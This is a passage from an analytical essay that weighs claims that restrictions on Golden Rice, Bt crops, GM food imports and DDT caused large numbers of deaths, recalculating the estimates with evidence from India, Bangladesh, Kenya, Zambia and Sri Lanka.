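Advocates have often cited very high death tolls. Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* quotes an estimate from *The Lancet*, for the early 2000s, that vitamin A deficiency kills 668,000 children under five each year. A 2015 paper by Gretchen Stevens and colleagues, which Wesseler and Zilberman cited in their reply, put the number at about 106,000 for 2013, with more than 95 percent of the deaths in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The Global Burden of Disease project later estimated roughly 24,000 for 2019. Part of this drop comes from changes in method, since Stevens counted only deaths from diarrhoea and measles, and researchers now assume that vitamin A has a smaller effect. But deficiency has also become less common. Stevens found that it affected 39 percent of young children in poor and middle-income countries in 1991 and 29 percent in 2013. In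 East and Southeast Asia, where people eat a lot of rice, it fell from 42 percent to 6 percent.

The Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency without Golden Rice. The government had been giving children vitamin A capsules since the 1990s, and a law passed in 2000 required manufacturers to add the vitamin to flour, sugar and cooking oil. Deficiency among young children fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008, then rose to 20 percent in 2013. Stone and Glover credit conventional nutrition programmes with halving it, which is plausible, though rising incomes may also have helped.

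India's improvement is large too, but its cause is less clear. Stein and colleagues left supplements out of their model, and when they were writing, only about a quarter of young children had received even one vitamin A capsule. By 2019–21 about 70 percent of children between nine months and three years had received a dose in the previous six months. Surveys of rural areas in the early 2000s found low blood levels of vitamin A in about 60 percent of young children, while a national survey in 2016–18 found them in fewer than 20 percent. The surveys covered different places, so the real fall may be smaller. In 2021 Sachdev, who had worked on the Golden Rice projections, and other Indian researchers argued that deficiency had become too rare in most states to justify giving capsules to every child.

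Capsules cannot explain all of the improvement, because each one raises blood levels of vitamin A for only a few months. Better diets and fewer infections probably explain much of it. Wesseler and Zilberman's answer to critics who say that Golden Rice is unnecessary may therefore still have some merit. They agreed that it would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone, but pointed out that deficiency persisted in South Asia and Africa and that the alternatives would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimated that Golden Rice would prevent a DALY more cheaply than supplements even in their low scenario, mainly because farmers can replant the seed each year without anyone paying for it again.

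### Reworking the 1.4 million

A better estimate for India needs a later start and a smaller effect on mortality. The calculation below begins with the undiscounted 2.04 million DALYs and changes one input at a time:

- **Benefit.** At full uptake, the rice prevents 204,053 DALYs a year in the low scenario. Of these, 155,500 come from 5,457 deaths at 28.5 DALYs each, and 48,500 from illness.
- **Start date.** Farmers get the rice at the beginning of 2012, as Stein and colleagues expected in the low scenario, and the count runs to the end of 2026. Uptake rises steadily over those 15 years, so it averages half of the final level.
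- **Mortality.** The number of deaths prevented is halved, in line with the drop in Cochrane's average from 24 to 12 percent.
- **Burden.** Deaths and illness from deficiency average 40 percent of Stein's level over the period. Deaths of Indian children under five from all causes fell from more than 2 million a year in the mid-2000s to about 700,000 in 2022.

| Step | DALYs, low scenario | Deaths, low scenario | Deaths, high scenario |
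|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full years, as in Wesseler and Zilberman | 2.04 million | 55,000 | 397,000 |
| Start in 2012, with gradual uptake to the end of 2026 | 1.53 million | 41,000 | 298,000 |
| Also halve the effect on mortality | 950,000 | 20,000 | 149,000 |
| Also reduce the burden to 40 percent | 380,000 | 8,200 | 60,000 |
| Start in 2017 instead | 170,000 | 3,600 | 26,000 |

The last row assumes that under any rules, breeders would have needed until 2017, the year PhilRice and IRRI applied for permits in the Philippines. Uptake would then average a third of its final level over the ten years to 2026.

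The likely death toll for India is therefore between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands, and the lower end deserves more weight. The high scenario requires the government to sell only Golden Rice in its ration shops and the rice to contain several times as much beta-carotene as GR2E has shown. If DEVTA's 4 percent is right, the death figures in the last two rows all fall by a further two-thirds. If small regular doses work as well as they did in Tamil Nadu, the high scenario could be too low. All of these figures also rest on the assumption that the rules caused the entire wait after the start date, although no Indian breeder had asked for permission to sell the rice.

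Stein and colleagues estimate that India grows about 70 percent of the rice produced in the three main target countries, India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. If the benefits were proportional to rice production, including the other two countries would raise the India-only estimates by about 40 percent.

Golden Rice could have been a good investment even if delaying it caused few deaths. The changes to mortality and burden cut the annual benefit in the low scenario by about three-quarters, which raises the cost of preventing a DALY from $19.40 to about $78. That is still below the World Bank's threshold for highly cost-effective, which Stein and colleagues put at a little over $200 in 2005 dollars.

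## Did limits on other genetically modified crops harm the poor?

No country has grown Golden Rice widely, so every estimate of the lives it might have saved is a projection. The evidence is better for some other genetically modified crops, because one country let farmers plant them while a neighbour refused. Most of these are Bt crops, which carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that poisons certain insects.

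### Eggplant in India and Bangladesh

A caterpillar called the fruit and shoot borer is a major pest of eggplant, or brinjal. In Bangladesh it destroys 30 to 60 percent of the crop even where farmers spray insecticide often, and they typically spray more than 80 times a season, according to *Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain*. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a Bt eggplant that kills the borer, and India's genetic engineering committee cleared it for sale in October 2009.

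The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities. In February 2010 he announced a moratorium until independent studies had settled doubts about the crop's safety. He pointed to disagreement among scientists, opposition from state governments and the lack of any urgent need for the crop. No Indian government has lifted the moratorium since.

Bangladesh went ahead with eggplant carrying the same transformation event. A public research institute bred it into local varieties, and the government approved four of them in 2013. Farmers did take it up, but slowly. Twenty planted the first crop in 2014, and *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* reports 20,695 growers by 2018, with 2,975 hectares, about 6 percent of the country's eggplant land. India's moratorium therefore does well on two of the five tests, since the crop was ready and the government clearly caused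 the delay.

The best evidence on what Indian farmers missed comes from a randomized trial in Bangladesh, reported in *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019). A survey firm randomly assigned 100 villages to grow Bt eggplant and 100 to grow an ordinary variety. About 1,200 farmers took part, each with a tenth-acre plot. Both groups got the same fertilizer, visits from farm advisers and training in handling pesticides.

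At the end of the season, the borer had infested 1.8 percent of Bt plants and 33.9 percent of non-Bt plants. Bt growers sprayed about 14 times, compared with 21.5 for other growers. The 2019 paper reports a 42 percent gain in yield and a 47 percent cut in pesticide costs. The journal version, *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021), reports 51 percent and 37.5 percent. The farmers' results did not change, but the earlier percentages are unconverted coefficients from equations in logarithms. Converting them gives almost exactly the later figures (1 − e^−0.47, for instance, is 37.5 percent).

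Profits rose by 38,048 taka per hectare, or about $450. The average household in the trial farmed 1.5 acres and used a tenth of its cropland for eggplant, so it would gain about $27 a season. Studies that did not assign farmers at random found much larger gains. *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh* describes a survey in which Bt growers earned $2,151 per hectare and other growers $357, a gap four times as large as the trial's. The survey covered a different season and more districts, which may explain part of the gap, but farmers who take up a new crop early also tend to be better farmers already, so the trial's figure is more reliable.

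The evidence on health is weaker than the evidence on yields. People in households growing Bt eggplant were 6.2 percentage points less likely to report a symptom that pesticides can cause, such as eye irritation, headache or nausea. Before the trial, 69 percent had reported at least one. Among people who already had chronic breathing or skin problems, the drop was 11.5 points. Ahmed and colleagues found no clear change in working days lost or in the cost of treatment. The farmers also knew which plants they were growing, which could have affected their answers, and many of the symptoms have other causes. Marginal Revolution's *Bt Eggplant is Great* (2020) listed less sickness among farmers as one of the results and gave the verdict "Wow!", though the yield gain deserves that enthusiasm more than the health result does.

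### Cotton, pesticides and deaths

The trial did not measure deaths, so it does not show how many lives less spraying would save. India has allowed Bt cotton since 2002. Using four surveys of Indian cotton farmers between 2002 and 2008, Shahzad Kouser and Matin Qaim, who also worked on the Golden Rice projections for India, found that Bt cotton halved pesticide spraying and cut the use of the most toxic chemicals by 70 percent. Farmers who grew it also reported fewer poisonings. Kouser and Qaim estimated that the crop was preventing several million poisonings a year, but these were mostly short illnesses that farmers remembered, such as skin irritation and nausea, not deaths.

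The benefit shrank over time. K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone reported in 2020 that the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, had become resistant to the Bt proteins and that other insects had multiplied. By 2018 Indian farmers were spending more on insecticide per hectare than before Bt cotton arrived. In 2017 more than 20 people died after spraying cotton in Yavatmal, a district in Maharashtra where nearly all the cotton was Bt.

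A rough calculation gives the scale for eggplant. Indian police records list about 7,000 deaths from accidental pesticide poisoning in 2015. Suppose that eggplant accounts for 3 percent of them, that half of India's growers would have switched, and that Bt eggplant cuts spraying and deaths by a third:

7,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 35 deaths a year

If eggplant accounted for 10 percent of the deaths, the toll would be about 120 a year. Over the 16 years since the moratorium began, the total would be roughly 600 to 1,900. The 3 and 10 percent figures are guesses, and police records miss many deaths. Far more Indians die by deliberately swallowing pesticide. Some of them might have lived if farmhouses had held less of it, but nobody has measured whether Bt crops affect the number of these deaths. On this evidence, the moratorium mainly cost farmers money.

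### Three delayed crops in Africa

In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Wesseler, Smart and colleagues estimated much larger losses of life from delays to insect-resistant maize in Kenya, insect-resistant cowpea in Benin, Niger and Nigeria, and disease-resistant cooking bananas in Uganda. They used a real-option model similar to the one Wesseler and Zilberman had used to value the Golden Rice delay.

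They used a model of supply and demand to estimate how much farmers and buyers would gain from harvest increases ranging from 12.5 percent for cowpea to 20 percent for bananas. They assumed that adoption would level off at 40 percent after 20 years. They then added the benefit of having fewer stunted children, who are much too short for their age because of poor food or health, and valued each case prevented at $1,000.

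To estimate the number of cases, they assumed that extra food supplying 10 percent of people's calorie needs would cut stunting by 10 percent. A lower estimate, based on other researchers' work, reduced the benefit by about 90 percent in Kenya and Uganda. The table shows their results for a one-year delay.

| Crop and country | Loss to farmers and buyers | Loss from stunting | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
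| Maize, Kenya | $19 million | $3 million to $31 million | 440 to 4,000 |
| Cowpea, Nigeria | $28 million | $5 million to $19 million | 100 to 3,000 |
| Bananas, Uganda | $52 million | $5 million to $45 million | 500 to 5,500 |

The estimates of deaths are far less certain than the financial estimates, and it is not clear what period they cover. Wesseler and colleagues write that Uganda could have saved 500 to 5,500 lives "over the past decade", but they also say that their death figures show the effect of a one-year delay. If the estimate of 4,000 deaths in Kenya is for one year, insect-resistant maize would have prevented about one in 20 deaths among Kenyan children under five. That is hard to believe for a crop that raises the maize harvest by about 13 percent on fewer than half the farms.

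The Ugandan estimate also starts too early. Wesseler and colleagues assume that farmers could have had a banana resistant to black sigatoka, a leaf disease, in 2007, but its field trials only began that year, and the paper's own table lists its later status as unknown. Kenya's date of 2006 comes from the maize project's schedule. One of the genetic modifications used in that project was MON810, and by 2007 South African researchers had found that a major African stem borer was becoming resistant to it. Kenyan farmers might have had the same problem.

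The case that limits harmed the poor is strongest for genetically modified cowpea, because farmers did eventually get it. Wesseler and colleagues expected a release in 2017, and Nigerian farmers first planted the crop in June 2021, according to *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* estimates the crop's total benefit to Nigeria at $336 million, about half of Wesseler's $710 million, with more than three-quarters going to farmers. In Wesseler's model, buyers get two-thirds of the benefit, mostly through cheaper food. If farmers keep most of the gain, fewer hungry families who buy their food would benefit. Wesseler's model also has Nigerian cowpea consumption rising by 25 percent when the harvest rises by only 12.5 percent. Four years of delay probably cost Nigeria tens of millions of dollars and could have caused between very few deaths and the low thousands.

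### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought and bad policy left about 14 million people in southern Africa short of food, nearly 3 million of them in Zambia. The United States offered maize through the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, and some of it was genetically modified. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted modified maize if it was milled first, because farmers could plant whole kernels. Zambia refused it even as flour, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. The government confirmed its decision in October, after a team of Zambian scientists had toured South Africa, Europe and the United States.

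Critics predicted mass starvation, and the World Health Organization warned that at least 300,000 people could die across the region within six months. Those deaths did not occur. The World Food Programme took the modified maize out of Zambia and brought in other grain, and in 2003 the Zambian maize harvest roughly doubled. A Zambian Red Cross official later said his organisation had recorded no deaths from hunger.

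However, nobody counted deaths carefully. Hungry people often die of measles, diarrhoea or AIDS, and doctors attribute the deaths to those diseases. Zambia avoided a disaster largely because others found it replacement food, which came late and cost money that could have fed people elsewhere. The refusal may well have killed some Zambians, but the evidence does not support a toll in the tens of thousands.

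### Kenya's ban

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats fed genetically modified maize or the weedkiller Roundup developed more tumours and died sooner. The study used 200 rats in groups of ten, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age. With groups that small, chance could easily have produced the differences. Two months later Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food, and the public health minister cited the study. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014. Kenya kept its ban for nearly nine years after the retraction.

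President William Ruto's government lifted the ban on 3 October 2022, during a severe drought. The courts have been reversing one another ever since.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Cabinet bans modified food | Ban in force |
| October 2022 | Cabinet lifts the ban | Imports allowed |
| Late 2022 | High Court suspends imports during a lawsuit | Imports stopped |
| October 2023 | Environment court rejects a separate challenge | Suspension continues |
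| November 2024 | High Court rules for the government | Imports allowed |
| March 2025 | Court of Appeal blocks the policy until it decides the case | Imports stopped |

In the 2023 case, the environment court found no evidence that the crops endangered health or the environment, News Central reported. The appeal judges did not overturn that finding. Their order keeps the earlier restrictions on importing, growing and eating modified crops in place while they consider the case, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court of Appeal bars importation of GMO foods*. They expected to hold another hearing in late 2025, but in *Kenya should remove restrictions on GMO maize imports from SA*, Sihlobo (2026) complained that the ban was still keeping out South African maize in September 2026. He is the chief economist of a South African agricultural business group whose members would gain from the trade.

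A separate lawsuit in the city of Kisumu seeks to stop farmers growing a Bt maize that Kenya's biosafety regulator approved in 2025. KBC's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya* reports that the hearings have ended and the judge asked for written arguments by July 2026. No judgment had been reported by September.

The import ban probably did little harm in ordinary years, when Kenya could buy what it needed from Tanzania and Uganda. During the 2017 drought, it had to import white maize from Mexico. The ban matters more in 2026. In *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) halved their harvest forecast and expect Kenya to need a record 2.3 million tonnes of imports. Their forecasts of exports from Zambia, Tanzania and Uganda total 1.6 million tonnes, so Kenya would fall short even if it bought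 all of them. South Africa expects to export 2.5 million tonnes, most of it genetically modified.

Zambia could close the gap by selling its entire surplus of 1.47 million tonnes, but it may hold some back in case its next harvest is poor. Maize already costs more than $387 a tonne in Kenya. If the shortage drives prices much higher and hungry children die, the ban will be one cause. A 50 percent tariff on maize from the Americas would be another. The government could suspend the tariff regardless of what the judges decide.

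### The opponents' strongest reasons

Many opponents in Africa and Asia care less about whether the food is poisonous than about who will control farming. When Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in March 2025, David Otieno of the Kenya Peasants League, which helped bring the case, said modified crops "deepen dependency", according to NationofChange's *Kenya Court of Appeal blocks government's import of GMOs* (2025). A farmer who relies on a patented seed has little protection if the company raises the price or stops selling it.

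The strength of this objection depends on who owns the seed. Bangladeshi farmers get Bt eggplant from public agencies at little or no cost. Kenya's Bt maize contains a trait developed by Monsanto, now part of Bayer, so the worry is more reasonable there. Stephen Mugo, a maize breeder who testified for the government in the Kisumu case, said that farmers could still choose other seed, and that no company had gained a monopoly over Bt cotton in the more than five years Kenya had grown it. This is somewhat reassuring, but five years is a short time and cotton is a minor crop in Kenya.

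Kenyan law has made farmers dependent on bought seed even without genetically modified crops. A 2012 law made sharing seed from community seed banks punishable by up to two years in prison, until a High Court judge struck down that part of it, according to Castanet's *Kenyan court declares law banning seed sharing unconstitutional*.

Zambia had a practical reason for caution in 2002, because European buyers might have refused its produce if farmers had planted the aid maize. Wesseler and colleagues count deaths from lower harvests but not from lost exports. An estimate that includes one should include the other, since lost export income can also harm poor families. In 2026 Zambia's maize can enter Kenya partly because it is not genetically modified, so growing only conventional maize has some commercial value.

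Opponents also object to how governments decide. Kenya's cabinet imposed the ban in 2012 and lifted it in 2022, both times before most Kenyans had any say. In 2002 Zambians had to choose between hunger and food they distrusted. People can reasonably want a say in what they plant and eat even if the crop is safe. Their objections don't reduce the number of deaths from a delay, but fewer people may plant or eat a crop if they distrust it or think the decision was forced on them.

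Of these reasons, seed dependence and export markets can affect survival, because they affect what poor families can earn. But they are reasons not to plant a crop, and a country can act on them while still accepting the crop as food. Zimbabwe imports genetically modified maize but does not let its farmers plant it. Three of Zambia's neighbours did much the same in 2002 by insisting that the maize be milled into flour, which cannot be planted. Kenya could protect its seed and still buy South African maize during the shortage if it milled the grain at the port, but the Court of Appeal's order rules that out too.

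## Did a ban on DDT cause millions of malaria deaths?

The third precedent is DDT, a cheap insecticide that keeps working for months after spraying and undoubtedly saved lives. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it kills insects, and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1948. During the Second World War, Allied forces used it against the lice that spread typhus and the mosquitoes that spread malaria. According to the graveyard argument, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 bestseller about the dangers of pesticides, turned rich countries against DDT, and their bans led to millions of malaria deaths in poor countries.

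### Who makes the claim

J. Gordon Edwards, an American entomologist who defended DDT for decades, wrote in 2004 that "the worldwide effect of the U.S. ban has been millions of preventable deaths". In The New Atlantis (2012), the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin cited estimates that restrictions on DDT had killed more than 100 million people in Africa alone. Sinn attributes about as many deaths to six decades of American drug regulation.

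In a 2008 article for *Prospect*, John Quiggin, an Australian economist, and Tim Lambert, a computer scientist and blogger, traced how the claim spread. Edwards's attacks on Carson remained on the fringe until the 1990s, when the American activist Steven Milloy took them up. Milloy led the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly funded. He later published a "malaria clock" that blamed the ban for every malaria death since 1972. Roger Bate, a British economist, founded Africa Fighting Malaria with Richard Tren in 2000. In the book chapter *How Precaution Kills*, Bate blamed unwarranted fears about DDT for a resurgence of malaria.

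Mainstream journalists made a milder case. The Wilson Quarterly's *DDT to the Rescue* summarises an April 2004 *New York Times Magazine* article by Tina Rosenberg, which called DDT the best single weapon against malaria and urged the United States to encourage its use in countries such as Uganda and Kenya. She argued that poor countries used too little DDT, which could be true even if nobody had banned it for malaria control.

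### What the United States banned

American farmers had been using less DDT for years before the government banned it. *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that use peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and fell to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant. Most of the remaining DDT was used on cotton.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued to end the remaining uses, and the EPA held seven months of hearings. In April 1972 Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner, recommended keeping the farm uses that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him in June. In his opinion, published in *Consolidated DDT Hearings* (1972), Ruckelshaus found that DDT persists for years in soil and water, builds up in the food chain and thins the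 eggshells of some birds. He also thought it might cause cancer in people, because it had caused tumours in mice. Since farmers had substitutes for nearly every crop, he cancelled almost all farm use from 31 December 1972.

Ruckelshaus's order let health officials go on using DDT against insects that carry disease. They had other chemicals, but he thought it unwise to leave them with only one or two. He also wrote that the EPA would not "presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries", and that American pesticide law did not cover exports. Edwards and Zubrin complain that he attended none of the hearings and ignored Sweeney's finding that DDT was not a cancer hazard. Even if they are right, their complaint concerns the use of DDT on American cotton, because the order did not restrict malaria control.

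The order did put lives at risk, as Ruckelshaus acknowledged. Methyl parathion, the main substitute for DDT on cotton, breaks down quickly in the environment but is far more poisonous to the people who spray it. He delayed the ban for six months so that the government could teach farm workers to handle methyl parathion.

Manufacturers went to court to overturn the order, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued to remove its exceptions, including the one for public health. Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* reports that the appeals court rejected both challenges. Campaigners therefore failed to get the total ban they sought in the United States.

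US exports of DDT fell from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). The US ban took effect on the last day of 1972, so it cannot have directly caused that fall. The main foreign-aid buyers were the US Agency for International Development and the United Nations, which bought DDT for malaria control. The most likely reason for the fall is that the worldwide malaria eradication programme, which had needed large amounts of DDT, ended in 1969. The last American manufacturer kept making DDT for export until the early 1980s.

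### What the Stockholm Convention allows

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004, is the closest thing to a worldwide ban. Its *Annex B* prohibits making or using DDT except to control insects that carry disease. A country that wants to use DDT must follow World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines and must lack a safe, effective and affordable local alternative. It must notify the treaty's secretariat, which must immediately add it to a register. Members review at least every three years whether the world still needs DDT, with the goal of eventually eliminating it.

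Bate, who attended the negotiations, recalls that several major environmental groups demanded a total ban by 2007. Quiggin and Lambert say that the World Wide Fund for Nature proposed a target date for ending DDT use but dropped the idea during the talks. Bate credits the change to protests from several hundred malaria scientists and some southern African health ministries. A ban by 2007 might have killed people, but governments never adopted one.

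The Stockholm Convention's current DDT register, *Acceptable Purposes*, listed 13 countries in August 2026, among them India, South Africa, Ethiopia and Zambia. Zimbabwe joined in 2018 and Micronesia in 2020. Eight others have withdrawn, including China in 2014 and Mozambique in 2024. The listed countries are not necessarily spraying DDT. Botswana, for example, switched to another insecticide in 1998 because it could not get good-quality DDT and people complained about stains on their walls. It stayed on the register in case a mosquito that only DDT could kill invaded.

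### How spraying houses stops malaria

A female mosquito picks up the malaria parasite when she bites an infected person, but she cannot pass it on until it has matured inside her, which takes about ten days in a warm climate. Many malaria mosquitoes bite indoors at night and then rest on a wall. In indoor residual spraying, workers coat the inside walls of houses with insecticide to kill mosquitoes that rest there. A coat of DDT lasts about six months.

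Most mosquitoes die before the parasite matures, so even a modest cut in their lifespan can greatly reduce transmission. In the standard model, the spread of malaria is proportional to

pⁿ ÷ (−ln p)

where p is a mosquito's chance of surviving each day and n is the number of days the parasite needs to mature. The top of the fraction is the chance that she lives long enough to become infectious, and dividing by −ln p accounts for how long she then goes on biting. If p is 0.9 and n is 10, the result is about 3.3. If spraying lowers p to 0.7, the result is 0.08, about 40 times lower.

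A 40-fold reduction is enough to end malaria in some places but not others. If each case would otherwise lead to 20 more, spraying cuts that to an average of half a case, and the disease dies out. If each case would lead to 400 more, as some estimates suggest for parts of tropical Africa, spraying cuts that to 10. Spraying there could save many lives by reducing infections, but it could not eliminate malaria by itself.

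### The eradication programme, 1955 to 1969

WHO launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955 with a plan to spray houses for several years, until the parasite had almost died out in the local population, and then stop. Health workers would find and treat the remaining cases. Stopping saved money, and WHO hoped to finish before mosquitoes became resistant.

The programme eliminated malaria from much of southern Europe, several Caribbean islands and other places. *The Global Health System* counts 25 countries where the programme achieved considerable success. Most were islands or fairly rich, and the few poor ones had good health services and seasonal malaria.

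Advocates of DDT sometimes credit it with ending malaria in the United States. Zubrin writes that the country had between one and six million cases a year before the war and almost none by 1952. The Nation's *Don't Blame Environmentalists for Malaria* argues that drained swamps, electricity and screened houses had nearly ended American malaria before the spraying campaign of 1947 to 1951, and quotes a doctor from that campaign who said "we kicked a dying dog". DDT probably ended American malaria sooner, but the United States is a poor guide to what DDT could have done in Nigeria.

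The programme barely reached tropical Africa, where malaria killed the most people. According to *A sticky situation*, planners worried about operational and technical difficulties. In the 1970s WHO tested their pessimism at Garki in northern Nigeria, where teams sprayed houses with an insecticide other than DDT and gave whole villages antimalarial drugs. Infections fell but transmission continued. Africans may well have died because their houses weren't sprayed in the 1950s and 1960s, but the decision to leave most of them out of the programme came before *Silent Spring*.

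In 1969 the governments that run WHO accepted that malaria could not yet be eradicated worldwide. *The Global Health System* lists several causes: donors tired of paying, people objected to the measures, mosquitoes became resistant, and in many places mosquitoes were too hard to eliminate. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, which draws lessons from the eradication programme, adds that countries without good public health services could not sustain their gains. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, recommend flexible programmes within national health systems instead of separate campaigns.

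Money then became even scarcer. From 1975 to 1994, foreign governments gave less than $20 million a year for malaria control in all the affected countries combined. Any estimate of deaths from the loss of DDT has to exclude deaths caused by this underfunding, which also deprived people of drugs and clinics.

### Sri Lanka

Advocates cite Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, more than any other country. The table's figures for years after 1964 are rounded from official counts.

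| Year | Reported malaria cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million | DDT spraying spreads across the island |
| 1963 | 17 | The lowest count |
| 1964 | 29, according to Quiggin and Lambert | Spraying stops |
| 1965–66 | A few hundred a year | Health workers look for remaining cases |
| 1967 | 3,500 | Malaria starts to spread again |
| 1968 | 440,000 | Epidemic, and a return to DDT |
| 1969 | 540,000 | Epidemic continues |
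| 1972 | 130,000 | DDT brings cases down for a time |
| 1975 | 400,000 | Resistance spreads, and malathion is replacing DDT |
| 1980 | 48,000 | Malathion in use across the island |

Malaria cases fell greatly between 1946 and 1963, though slightly less than recorded. Clinics diagnosed most of the early cases from symptoms alone, while health workers later confirmed cases with blood tests.

Zubrin blames the epidemic on Carson, writing that her warning led several governments to halt their DDT programmes and calling the Sri Lankan halt a "banning". *Silent Spring* came out two years before spraying stopped, so it could have influenced the decision. But under the eradication plan, countries were supposed to stop spraying at exactly this point, and WHO praised Sri Lanka's success. Sri Lanka also went back to DDT as soon as malaria returned, which would have been unlikely if the government had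 banned it out of fear. The halt came eight years before the American farm ban and 37 years before the Stockholm Convention.

The epidemic does show how dangerous it can be to stop spraying early. Dry weather in 1967 and 1968 left pools in the riverbeds, where the island's main malaria mosquito breeds, and health workers did not find cases fast enough to contain the outbreak. Most of the half a million cases were vivax malaria, which causes weeks of fever but kills far less often than the falciparum parasite that dominates in Africa.

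In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway answer the advocates by writing that Sri Lanka did not stop using DDT because of what the United States did "or for any other reason", and that it kept spraying even after DDT stopped working (quoted in LitCharts' *DDT Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*). This is a fair description of the early 1970s, but it is wrong about 1964, when spraying did stop, and it could mislead readers into thinking that resistance caused the 1968 epidemic. As Quiggin and Lambert correctly report, the halt came first, followed by the epidemic and then resistance.

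Malaria returned to Sri Lanka in the 1980s despite malathion spraying. Sri Lanka continued to fight the disease with other insecticides, bed nets and quick treatment, and WHO declared the country free of malaria in 2016.

### India

India shows the same pattern on a larger scale. According to an article for the Cato Institute, spraying cut malaria cases from 100 million a year in 1953 to 150,000 in 1966, and deaths from nearly a million a year in the 1940s to about 1,500. The article says that the American ban in the 1970s led aid agencies to turn against DDT, that mosquitoes rebounded, and that India had about 2.6 million cases by 1997.

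Most of the resurgence came too early to fit this explanation. India's official count of malaria cases passed a million in 1971, the year before Ruckelshaus's decision, and peaked at more than six million in 1976. By 1997, where the article's account ends, cases had been well below the peak for two decades. India never banned DDT for malaria control. A government company, Hindustan Insecticides, makes it, and India has been the world's largest user in recent decades. Cases rose because mosquitoes in many districts had become resistant, insecticide was in short supply, and local health services were too weak to take over when spraying stopped. Reduced foreign aid probably made the shortages worse, so donors may bear some of the blame, but much of that reduction followed the end of the eradication programme.

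### 500 million lives saved, 100 million lost

Defenders of DDT often say that it had prevented 500 million deaths from malaria by 1970. The number comes from a 1970 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Zubrin quotes the passage, which introduces the number with "it is estimated that" and does not name who made the estimate. Edwards's quotation omits those words, so the estimate reads as a finding.

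The figure of 500 million deaths prevented cannot be right. According to the report, DDT prevented them in "little more than two decades", which would be 20 million a year over 25 years. Malaria killed roughly 3 million people a year before DDT, and about 50 million people a year died of all causes in the 1950s. If DDT had ended malaria everywhere on the day it went on sale, it would have prevented about 3 million × 25 = 75 million deaths by 1970. It prevented far fewer, because most of tropical Africa went unsprayed.

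The Cato Institute's numbers imply that India alone avoided 10 to 15 million malaria deaths between 1953 and 1970, though antimalarial drugs prevented some of these. A worldwide total in the low tens of millions is plausible. The figure of 500 million may have started as an estimate of illnesses, or of people living in areas that spraying had protected.

Four government scientific committees had meanwhile recommended gradually phasing out DDT in the United States. One of these recommendations came in 1969 from a committee of the National Research Council, the academy's research arm. Praising DDT for helping to control malaria was consistent with wanting to end its use on American farms.

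Zubrin's figure of 100 million African deaths fails a similar check. Between 1972 and his 2012 article, it would average 2.5 million a year. Christopher Murray and colleagues, whose 2012 estimates are among the highest, put African malaria deaths at about 1.6 million in 2004, the worst year. Even if every year had been that bad, malaria would have killed 64 million Africans in 40 years, including those DDT could not have saved. Edwards puts malaria deaths worldwide at 1 to 2.5 million a year. Multiplying the top of that range by 40 years gives exactly 100 million, but this treats the restrictions as the cause of every malaria death in the world, as Milloy's clock did.

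### How farms bred resistant mosquitoes

A few mosquitoes in any large population carry genes that help them survive DDT. When spraying kills the others, the survivors produce a larger share of the next generation. Suppose that one mosquito in a million is resistant at the start, and spraying is so widespread that the ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes doubles every generation. Resistant mosquitoes become the majority after 20 generations, or about a year. If lighter spraying raises the ratio by only 10 percent a generation, the same change takes about 145 generations, or roughly six to eight years. The numbers are invented and the genetics simplified, but the example shows why the amount of exposure matters.

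House spraying exposes mainly adult females that come indoors. Farm spraying also reaches males, and larvae when the chemical runs off into ditches and flooded fields. It therefore exposes much more of the mosquito population and leaves fewer unexposed mosquitoes to dilute the resistance genes. In 1981 Georganne Chapin and Robert Wasserstrom argued in *Nature* that pesticides on cotton and other crops had helped malaria return in Central America and India. Quiggin and Lambert blame farm use for the resistance that made DDT ineffective in Sri Lanka, and point out that Carson had warned of this danger.

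Twenty years of house spraying would have selected for resistance even without spraying on farms, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. The Nation reports that mosquitoes in Nigeria were resistant to dieldrin, a related insecticide, by 1955, and that some in Venezuela had started avoiding sprayed walls by 1957. By 1972, 19 species of malaria mosquito were resistant to DDT.

Limits on farm use can therefore save lives by keeping an insecticide effective for longer. The calculation of net deaths should count these lives under P, the deaths that the rule prevented, but the advocates' tolls leave them out. The 1972 order probably prevented few malaria deaths this way, because it covered only American fields. Limits in countries with malaria could prevent more. India stopped farm use in 1989, and the Stockholm Convention extended the prohibition to its other members. By then resistance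 to DDT was widespread, so these rules probably came too late to provide much of the benefit.

### What Bate still claims

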